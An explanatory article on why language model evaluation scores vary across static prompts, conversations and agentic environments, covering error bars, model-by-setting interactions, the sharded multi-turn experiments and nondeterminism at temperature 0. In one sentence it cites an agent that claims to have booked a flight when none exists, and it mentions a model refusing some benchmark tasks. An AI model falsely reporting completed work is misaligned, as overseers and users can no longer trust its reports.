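# How language model evaluation results vary with the interaction setting, and how to measure the uncertainty

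## What does an evaluation score measure, and what makes it vary?

A language model evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a rule to decide whether the output is good. A benchmark is a set of such tests, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks the system solved. Companies use these scores to choose which model to deploy, and researchers use them to compare methods. A few percentage points often separate the top places in a public ranking.

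Tests of early language models nearly always consisted of one question and one answer. Many current tests are conversations, and others have the model work on a code repository or a customer database over many steps. The score then depends on many things besides the model, including chance. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the research on this problem, argues that evaluators still tend to treat models as deterministic functions, which return the same output for the same input. In practice, the result varies with the sampling method, the hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure.

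### One task in three forms

Suppose a phone company's customer has no mobile data because the phone is in airplane mode and the company has not switched on roaming for the line. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a customer-service benchmark whose telecom part is made up of faults like this. An evaluator could turn this fault into a test in at least three ways.

When the task is given as a static prompt, one message contains the complaint, the state of the phone, the account record and the company's troubleshooting rules. The model answers once with the steps it recommends, and a grader compares the answer with the known fix.

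In the multi-turn version of the task, the model under test gets the details over several messages. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer and opens with something like "my data isn't working". The model under test has to ask what the status bar shows and whether the customer is abroad, then talk the customer through the repair.

In the remaining form, nobody plays the customer. The model gets a ticket that describes the problem and a set of tools, which are functions that look up the account, enable roaming or toggle airplane mode on a simulated phone. The model writes a tool call, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This program, which also keeps the history and supplies the tools, is called the scaffold, or harness. A model together with its scaffold is an agent, and whatever the agent acts on (here the phone and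 the company's database) is the environment. The grader can ignore what the agent wrote, which may be false, and check whether the data connection works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

A run, which some evaluators call a trial, is one complete pass through a task or a benchmark. A trajectory is the full record of a run on one task, including every message, tool call and tool result. Real benchmarks mix the three forms. In the standard telecom test from Barres and colleagues, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools, and the agent must persuade the customer to use theirs.

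### The parts that can differ

Two evaluators who report a score on "the same benchmark" may have made different choices at every row of this table.

| Part of the test | Static prompt | Conversation | Agent in an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sample | Which questions | Which customers and faults | Which faults and starting states |
| Prompt wording | Question template, answer format | Instructions, opening message | Instructions, tool descriptions |
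| Sampling | Random draws within one answer | Random draws in every reply | Random draws at every step |
| Serving hardware and software | Affects one answer | Affects every reply | Affects every step, and speed under a time limit |
| Scaffold | Little or none | Keeps the history | Tools, history, step limits |
| Environment | None | None, unless the model has tools | Database, files, memory, time limits |
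| Simulated user | None | The model and instructions behind the customer | None, unless a customer takes part |
| Grader | Answer key or judge model | Judge model or check of the result | Check of the final state, software tests |

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software samples a token from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of zero removes most but not all of the randomness. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied hardware, software and numerical precision in controlled experiments and measured when the outputs diverged.

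Static and agentic tests differ most in the environment row. A static benchmark grades text, so the memory of the machine that runs the test doesn't affect the result. An agent that installs packages and runs programs can fail because the machine runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* argues that two agents with different resource budgets and time limits are not taking the same test.

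### Chance variation and the words for it

A system's score varies from run to run even when the tasks and setting stay the same. If five runs score 68, 68, 70, 72 and 72, the mean is 70. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. To estimate it from a sample, statisticians divide the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of scores, which here gives (4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2 points, and describes a typical distance between one run's score and the mean.

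The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if somebody repeated the whole evaluation many times. A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. With a score of 70 and a standard error of 2, the interval is about 66 to 74. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Charts of model scores often show only one standard error on each side, and a bar that short contains the true value only about two times in three. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticises this practice because readers take the bar for the range where the true value lies.

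Chance variation in scores is easy to mistake for an effect of the setting. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently. Its *why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. The programs word the question differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of an unchanged program varied about as much, so the experiment doesn't show whether wording had a small effect on this model.

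Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that the results of repeated evaluations often vary more than a simple coin-flip model predicts, especially when the system being tested is an agent.

### Setting effects and interactions

Running an evaluation more times reduces chance error, but not error from conditions that all the runs share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but all wrong.

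Changing the setting can raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, which is a simple setting effect. It can also move some models' scores more than others, which statisticians call an interaction between model and setting. The example that follows uses two invented models and assumes for now that there are enough runs to make chance negligible.

| | Static prompts | Conversation | Change |
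|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Model B | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| Average | 77.5 | 65 | −12.5 |

The average setting effect is −12.5 points. If conversation lowered both scores by that amount, A would score 67.5 and B 62.5, leaving A five points ahead. A actually scores 7.5 points below that prediction and B 7.5 above it. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, −20 − (−5) = −15 points, and it turns A's lead of 5 into a deficit of 10. A uniform effect of any size leaves the gap between models unchanged, so reordering them requires an interaction that runs against the leader and exceeds the original lead.

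The same arithmetic in general form is

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{model} + \text{setting} + \text{interaction} + \text{chance}.$$

The overall mean here is 71.25. Model A averages 70 over the two settings, so its model term is −1.25. Static prompts average 77.5, so their term is +6.25. The mean and these two terms add up to 76.25, but A's actual static score is 80, so the interaction term is +3.75. This term has the same size in all four cells, positive in two and negative in two, and the four sizes add up to the 15. Averaging over settings would put B ahead, 72.5 to 70, and hide that A is the better choice for anyone who only sends single prompts.

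Measured scores vary by chance, and the interaction is calculated from four of them, so it includes the error in each. If every score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of $\sqrt{4 \times 2^2} = 4$ points, twice that of a single score. An interaction of 15 points would then be convincing, but one of 5 points would not. Evaluators therefore need more data to show that a setting favours one model than to show that a model's score is roughly right.

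Barres and colleagues provide a real case in which the models' order did not change. They ran the telecom tasks in the standard form and in a form with no user, where the agent received a ticket and controlled all the tools itself. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than its gpt-4.1 in both forms. Adding the user lowered the score of gpt-4.1 by 18 points and that of o4-mini by 25, so the average setting effect is −21.5 points and the two drops differ by 7. The large common drop is much better established than the difference, because with 114 tasks and four runs of each, chance could have produced a good part of those 7 points.

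The ranking of models did change in *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a coding test in which agents fix software bugs while a simulated developer releases information turn by turn. Within one turn, Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 31.9% of the 72 tasks and GPT-6-Astra resolved 12.5%, which put Fable 5.1 ahead by 14 tasks. Within eight turns, Fable 5.1 resolved 76.4% and GPT-6-Astra 81.9%, which put Fable 5.1 behind by 4 tasks. That final gap is too small to be strong evidence by itself, and Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, which counted as failures. There is better evidence that Fable 5.1 lost its 14-task lead than that GPT-6-Astra overtook it.

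A comparison like this works only if the tasks stay the same. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on multi-turn tasks and seventh on general tasks, by the share of tasks solved in all three attempts. The two groups contain different tasks, so the change in rank may come from the content of the tasks rather than the multi-turn setting.

Interactions can have mundane causes. Anthropic describes a statistical-modelling task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, on which some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages. This works when memory is generous, but under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch, so the memory limit affects which approach succeeds.

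### What the score is meant to describe

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the object of measurement, which is what the score is supposed to describe. A customer about to buy a coding product wants a score for the whole product, including its scaffold, while a researcher comparing two models wants to exclude the scaffold's effect. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the scaffold together, so the researcher cannot infer the model's ability directly from an agent's score. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what is currently possible. The same model can get different scores under these two choices without either score being wrong.

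NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation. The trade outlet Executive Gov summarizes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the broader view and treats the questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". This changes what "repeat the evaluation" means in the definition of the standard error. Repeating an evaluation on a fixed set means running the same questions again, whereas repeating it for the population also means drawing new questions, which adds to the uncertainty.

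### Three forms of multi-turn test

The term "multi-turn" covers very different kinds of test, and the kind determines how much chance variation in one turn can affect later turns. In an episodic test, each turn sets a subtask that the grader can mark separately. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes most earlier multi-turn benchmarks as episodic. It also reports results on one episodic task, in which two models translated a ten-sentence document given to them two sentences at a time. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once, whereas scores dropped sharply on tasks where models had to piece together the requirements across turns.

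Scores can differ between turns even when each turn is scored separately. *ToolTurns* (2026) scores each subtask of a tool-using dialogue, and all nine models did better on the opening query than on either follow-up. The follow-ups are different subtasks, though, and may just be harder.

A replay test uses a recorded conversation. For example, the system under test answers turn three with the recorded first two turns as its history, and turn four comes from the recording regardless of what the system writes. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to compare routers, programs that pick which of several models should answer each message. Every router faces identical turns, which makes the comparison clean. The paper also uses live sessions, in which a simulated user responds to the chosen model's actual reply, so an early choice can change the later questions.

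In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the history before the model's reply at turn $t$ as $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is a message from the user or environment and each $a$ is a reply or action by the model. The model draws $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on $h_t$. In a replay, the recording fixes $h_t$, so an unlucky $a_1$ affects only the mark for turn one. An episodic test may keep the model's own replies in the history, so a bad reply can affect later ones, but it doesn't change the next subtask or its correct answer. To the extent that the subtasks are separable, the effect of a bad reply is confined to its own subtask. In a live exchange, $o_2$ depends on $a_1$, so two runs whose first replies differ by a word can receive different second messages and continue as different conversations. Laban and colleagues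 describe how a one-token difference in an early turn can lead to "cascading deviations".

The same model can have a different expected score, and a different spread around it, depending on how its conversations are graded. Suppose a model handles each of ten turns correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If a grader marks the turns separately, the expected score is 95%, and the score for one conversation has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the task succeeds only when all ten turns are correct, the expected score is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%, and each conversation scores either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of about 49 points.

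The calculation assumes that nothing repairs an error. This is too pessimistic for many live tests, because a user's reply can spread a correction as easily as a mistake. Yue and colleagues gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short, odd story with a hidden explanation. When the models could not ask questions, none of them solved any puzzles. With 20 rounds to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an answer, the best model solved 30.4% of the puzzles and the weakest solved 4.3%.

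## Do scores and rankings change when a task is spread over several turns?

Models nearly always score lower when they receive the contents of a prompt over several messages instead of all at once. Their rankings can also change, though much more on some tasks than on others. Most of the evidence builds on an experiment by Laban and colleagues, which three other groups repeated or adapted in 2026.

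### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing single-prompt benchmarks and split each one into "shards", short messages that carry one piece of information each. In one example, a school maths problem, the task is to work out how long a boy named Jay needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more messages add, one at a time, that the fight is with his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants, and how fast they melt. The first shard always gives the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order.

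The experiment has three main conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in a single prompt. In SHARDED, a user simulator holds all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulator can reveal the shard that contains the answer. In CONCAT, the model gets all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. CONCAT controls for wording, because if a model does well with the list and badly in the conversation, the phrasing of the shards can't explain the difference.

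Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions (Code), writing database queries (Database), writing calls to software tools (Actions), solving maths problems (Math), captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. They ran each of about 600 instructions ten times per model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model scored lower on every task when the task was spread over several turns (SHARDED) than when it was given in a single prompt (FULL), with an average relative drop of 39%. Scores fell even though the scoring rule favours SHARDED, where the grader marks every answer the model attempts during the conversation and counts the best one. FULL allows only one attempt.

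In CONCAT, the models kept 95% of their FULL score on average, so most of the loss in SHARDED comes from spreading the task over several turns rather than from rewording it. The smallest models, however, lost 8 to 14% from rewording alone. The 95% average is partly a result of selection, because before the main experiment the researchers discarded any instruction whose score with the joined shards was below 80% of its score with the original wording. This filter makes the comparison between CONCAT and SHARDED cleaner, but it also means that the 5% average loss understates how much careless rewording would lower scores.

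The 39% is also an average of relative drops, in which every task counts equally. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 7.6 to 3.4 on summaries (a 55% drop) and from 82.9 to 45.5 on Actions (a 45% drop). Its relative drop was smaller on Actions, even though it lost about nine times as many points there.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because the model's best results get worse or because its results become less consistent. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues used the ten scores $S$ that a model gets on the same instruction, each between 0 and 100, and defined

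$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

$P_{90}$ is the 90th percentile, a score that about nine runs in ten do not exceed, and $P_{10}$ is the 10th percentile. $A$ is called aptitude and $U$ is called unreliability, and both are averaged over instructions.

From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Averaged over the 15 models, the 90th percentile score fell from about 76 to 65, and the 10th percentile score fell from about 53 to 15. On static prompts, better models were also more consistent, with unreliability ranging from 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 49 for Llama 3.1-8B. In conversation, all 15 models had unreliability between 44 and 63. Laban and colleagues conclude that conversation mainly makes models less reliable and reduces their ability only a little.

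That conclusion needs care, because four of the six tasks are pass/fail and each run scores either 0 or 100. With ten scores and the usual linear interpolation, the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. If one run fails, the 10th percentile is 90 and unreliability is 10. If two runs fail, the two lowest scores are both 0, and unreliability rises to 100.

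| Failures in ten runs | Mean score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 80 to 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that fails two runs in ten therefore gets the same aptitude and the same unreliability as one that fails eight. If a model solves an instruction 95% of the time as a static prompt and 70% of the time in conversation, its expected unreliability over ten independent runs is about 12 for the static prompt and about 86 in conversation, while its expected aptitude is 100 in both. The only change is that the model succeeds less often, but this appears in the two metrics entirely as unreliability.

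The metrics can separate failures concentrated on a few instructions from failures spread over many. Laban and colleagues give a made-up case in which a model's average falls from 90 to 60 on ten instructions. If the model always solves six of them and never solves the other four, aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine in six or seven runs out of ten, both are 90. The real results look more like the second case. In conversation, models sometimes fail on many instructions that they can solve, which is why Laban and colleagues advise users to start a fresh conversation when one goes wrong.

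Their temperature test is better evidence that conversation itself makes results unstable. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, which still leaves a little randomness, cut its unreliability on static prompts from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, its unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the user simulator's temperature also set to 0.

### Is sharding too artificial?

People rarely give a model a task one fact at a time, so the test might produce failures that real users would never see. To check this, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each, regrouped the content into every number of shards from two to eight, and ran all the versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

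GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32 with one message, 45 with two shards and between 53 and 65 with more. Splitting a task over two messages is therefore enough to produce a large part of the effect. Unreliability was still higher in both models with eight shards than with two, so the figures don't quite support Laban and colleagues' claim that granularity has no major effect on reliability. The 31 instructions were more complex than usual (most in the main experiment have three to five shards), so splitting a simple request in two may reduce reliability less.

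This test only deals with the number of pieces. The simulated conversations are also unusual in that all the necessary information eventually arrives, and the user never gives up and seldom corrects the model. Laban and colleagues think that real conversations are harder for these reasons and that their results underestimate the problem. But the absence of corrections could make the results overestimate it, because real users who see a wrong answer will often say so. Incomplete requests are common. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and others in which annotators who had to get a given task done through a chat interface passed on the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

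The order of the shards is another possible artefact. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspected that shards in an illogical order confuse models, so they rearranged them to make each problem unfold naturally. GPT-4o-mini's average score on the four pass/fail tasks still fell from 86.9 to 53.6.

### Newer models

The drop is somewhat smaller in newer models, at least on the original tests. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found it shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. However, the article describes a comparison with CONCAT, while the 39% is relative to FULL. The original drop would have been about 36% relative to CONCAT, so the real improvement may be only three percentage points.

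Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found no such improvement. They adapted 414 of the pass/fail tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The average score fell from 91.7% to 55.4%, a relative drop of 40%. They graded only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best attempt, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 33%.

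Chen and colleagues also made the simulated user less orderly. In some conversations, the user adds two clarifications that change nothing. In others, the user proposes changing one requirement, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then either confirms or withdraws the change.

| How the task reaches the model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| One message | 91.7 |
| Conversation | 55.4 |
| Conversation with clarifications | 51.0 |
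| Conversation in which the user changes a requirement | 49.9 |
| Conversation in which the user proposes a change, then rejects it | 47.4 |

The models scored 90.9% on the changed tasks when they received them in one message, so the tasks themselves are not harder. These results support the view that Laban's tidy conversations underestimate the drop in scores, although the additional losses of 4 to 8 points are small compared with the 36 points that models lose from the split itself.

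The size of the drop differs greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On Code, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4-Flash from 98% to 95%, so for these models the drop has nearly disappeared. On Database, no model scored above 43% in conversation, and five of the eight scored either 42% or 43% after scoring at least 92% on single messages. Such different models seem unlikely to get lost to the same extent, so something in the conversations themselves, such as a missing detail, may set a common limit. The experiment has no CONCAT condition that could rule this out.

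### When the system can search for information

The pattern of lower consistency with little loss of aptitude doesn't always hold. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same three conditions for questions that require several facts, such as who married a man who starred in a particular TV series. It tested ten models on 750 questions, with five runs of each. The models answered either from memory or with one of seven retrieval methods, which search a document collection and give the model what they find. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the reference answer.

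Without retrieval, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0. Aptitude fell by 4.0 points and unreliability stayed at about 16, so good and bad runs got worse by similar amounts. With retrieval, the average fell by 5.1 points, but aptitude fell by only 1.9 while unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7. Only the results with retrieval resemble those of Laban and colleagues.

A likely reason is that the search results depend on how the user phrases each clue. The simulator rewords each clue in every run, and in one example Handa and Azad found 11 wordings of the same clue in 15 conversations. Different wordings can bring up different documents, which adds variation from run to run. A model that answers from memory doesn't search, so it doesn't have this source of variation.

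CONCAT is essential for interpreting the retrieval results, because an evaluator who compared only FULL and SHARDED would blame the conversation for a loss that came from the wording. Averaged over the seven methods, replacing the original question (FULL) with a list of clues (CONCAT) lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and delivering those clues over several turns (SHARDED) raised them by 0.6. With a simple keyword search, the rewording lowered scores by 11.7 points, and the turns raised them by 5.2, because the system searches again at every turn and gets more chances to find the right document.

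The extra searches masked some of the harm from conversation. Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs, one with the static prompt and one in conversation, where the system had found every necessary document in both. The score was 73.7 with the static prompt and 62.1 in conversation, so models had trouble combining facts that arrived at different times.

### Which rankings survive

On the Actions task, the models' scores fell by very different amounts, which can change their ranking. The table shows five of the 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested.

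| Model | FULL | Rank | SHARDED | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 1 | 72.0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 3 | 36.3 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 6 | 33.3 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.0 | 7 | 71.0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.9 | 13 | 45.5 | 10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led Llama 3.1-8B by 15 points on static prompts but trailed it by 9 in conversation. With about 100 instructions, the standard error of the 9-point deficit could be as large as 7 points, so the reversal is uncertain. The 24-point swing is hard to attribute to chance, because its standard error is about 8 points on pessimistic assumptions. As in the *UserSWE* coding test, it is much clearer that the leader lost its lead than that the other model overtook it.

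Rankings also change among newer models. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, which dates from 2024, rose from seventh of eight models on Actions to first in conversation, where it scored 56%, against 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4o-mini by about 4 points on static prompts but lost to it by 5 in conversation.

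Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Wang and colleagues published the correlation in their row of the next table, and the others are calculated from the scores in each paper.

| Comparison | Models | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, Code | 15 | 0.95 |
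| Laban and colleagues, Database | 15 | 0.69 |
| Laban and colleagues, Math | 15 | 0.68 |
| Laban and colleagues, Actions | 15 | 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues, Code | 8 | 0.98 |
| Chen and colleagues, Actions | 8 | −0.31 |
| Handa and Azad, with retrieval | 10 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, safety | 13 | 0.73 |
| Graf and colleagues, open-ended chat | 10 | 0.98 |

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to teenagers in risky situations, first with 715 single messages and then with 100 four-turn conversations. In the conversations, the user's messages follow a fixed script, but the model's own replies stay in the history. The rankings were broadly similar in the two tests, but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The correlation between the tests was 0.73 across 13 models, with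 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong. The single messages and the conversations also cover different situations, which alone could change some models' rankings.

The *TURNWISE* benchmark (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) takes requests from AlpacaEval, a single-prompt chat test, and puts up to seven related exchanges before each one, leaving the request unchanged. Another model wrote the replies in these exchanges, so every model tested gets the same history. The final request makes sense without that history. A judge then compares each model's answer with a strong model's answer to the request alone. The models ranked in almost the same order as on AlpacaEval.

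Graf and colleagues also had the judge compare each model's answer after a conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. If the conversation has no effect, the answer given after it should win half of these comparisons. That answer won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2, and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen did slightly better with the history than without it. These win rates measure how the setting affects each model, not which model is best. Llama 3.1 8B also had a win rate of 40.2%, although its AlpacaEval score is 16.3 and GPT-5 Chat's is 88.5.

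The correlations in the table are high mainly where the models' scores were far apart. On Code, the FULL scores in Laban's experiment run from 19 to 99, and the AlpacaEval scores in *TURNWISE* run from 16 to 89. On Actions, by contrast, nine of Laban's 15 models scored between 94 and 99 in FULL, and seven of Chen's eight scored between 93 and 98 on single messages. When scores are this close, the order depends on a few tasks, and a small interaction between model and setting can change it. A nearly saturated static benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which model will do best in conversation. Even a lead of 15 points does not always hold, as the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1-8B shows.

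### Why models do worse in conversation

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in their conversations and found that models often answer too early. On Code and Math, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the instructions that lead a model to answer early may be harder in other ways. But correct programs were also 27% longer in conversation than with static prompts, which suggests that models build on their early attempts instead of starting again.

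In another experiment, after an ordinary sharded conversation, the user told the model that its answers so far were wrong and restated all the shards in one last message. GPT-4o's average score on the four pass/fail tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no prior conversation. The last message contained all the information needed, so the 14-point gap must come from the conversation history, which includes the model's own wrong answers.

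For Laban and colleagues, this is a weakness of the models, and developers should train them to be more reliable. Liu and colleagues disagree. They argue that the model can do the task but misunderstands what the user wants, and they split the probability of a response $R$ after a conversation $C$ into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

$I$ stands for a possible intention of the user. $P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model infers this intention from the conversation, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability that it gives the response once the intention is clear. On this view, conversation reduces $P(I \mid C)$ but doesn't change $P(R \mid I)$. When users leave things out, the model assumes they want what an average user would want. Liu and colleagues think that answering early is a reasonable habit for a model whose training rewards helpfulness. They also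 think that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

One test of this added a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete instruction. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a handful of failed conversations and the successful static prompts for the same tasks. The model under test sees only the rewritten instruction. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6 to 73.9, closing about 61% of its gap to static prompts, and GPT-5.2's from 48.5 to 72.6, closing about 55%. A memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average only to 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

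The mediator results are good evidence that models misread conversations. They only weakly support the claim that the information is missing, because the mediator recovers most of what the model needs from the same conversation. The CONCAT results also count against that claim, since the same shards are nearly always enough when given in one message. Liu and colleagues also report that results became more consistent with the mediator, and infer that ambiguity had caused the instability. But they measure consistency as one minus the gap between the best and worst of five runs. On pass/fail tasks, this is the share of instructions on which all five runs agree, which tends to rise whenever a model that solved about half the tasks starts to solve more.

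Chen and colleagues found evidence for both sides of the dispute. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal. Scores also fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when a single message contained both the proposal and the rejection. Chance divergence between turns can't explain that drop, so some of the problem is models failing to work out what the user currently wants.

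Chen and colleagues, however, reduced the problem through training alone, without a mediator. They trained each of four small models to match, at the end of a conversation, the answer that a copy of the model would give if it received the whole task in one message. The average score across all conversation types rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Gemma-4-26B improved from 40% to 83% on ordinary Actions conversations. The models had trained on conversations in the same format as the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that format. Even so, a gain this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that better training cannot close the gap.

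For someone reading a score, the dispute is about what the score measures. A mediator is part of the scaffold, since it changes the model's input but not the model. An evaluator describing GPT-4o-mini alone would report 53.6 for these conversations, while a company whose product rewrites messages this way would report 73.9.

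## Why does the same agent get a different score when the test is run again?

An agent's score usually changes by a few percentage points between runs with the same model, scaffold and tasks. Some of this variation comes from the environment, and the rest comes from the software that runs the model, where a tiny numerical difference can change one token and eventually the outcome of the task.

### Ten runs of the same agent

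*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in an open-source program. Automated tests check whether the agent's change works.

The researchers tested three open models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE's developers used to train their model. Each combination ran at its usual temperature (between 0.2 and 1.0) and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories.

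The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
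| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Two single runs will usually be closer than that, because the best and worst of ten tend to be about three standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the table, two runs of an unchanged agent differ by at least 2 points about one time in three, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. A developer who changes a prompt, runs the benchmark once more and gains 2 points therefore has little evidence that the change helped. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version.

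Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores more stable. The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. The rises could be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by roughly a quarter, but the scores clearly still varied a lot at temperature 0. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chose it for stability would have measured a much weaker agent.

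### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different outputs because of rounding.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce every token, and the sums can depend on the order of the additions because computers store each number with a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

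Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole list. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each list between several cores and then adds their partial sums. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding in the calculations behind each answer.

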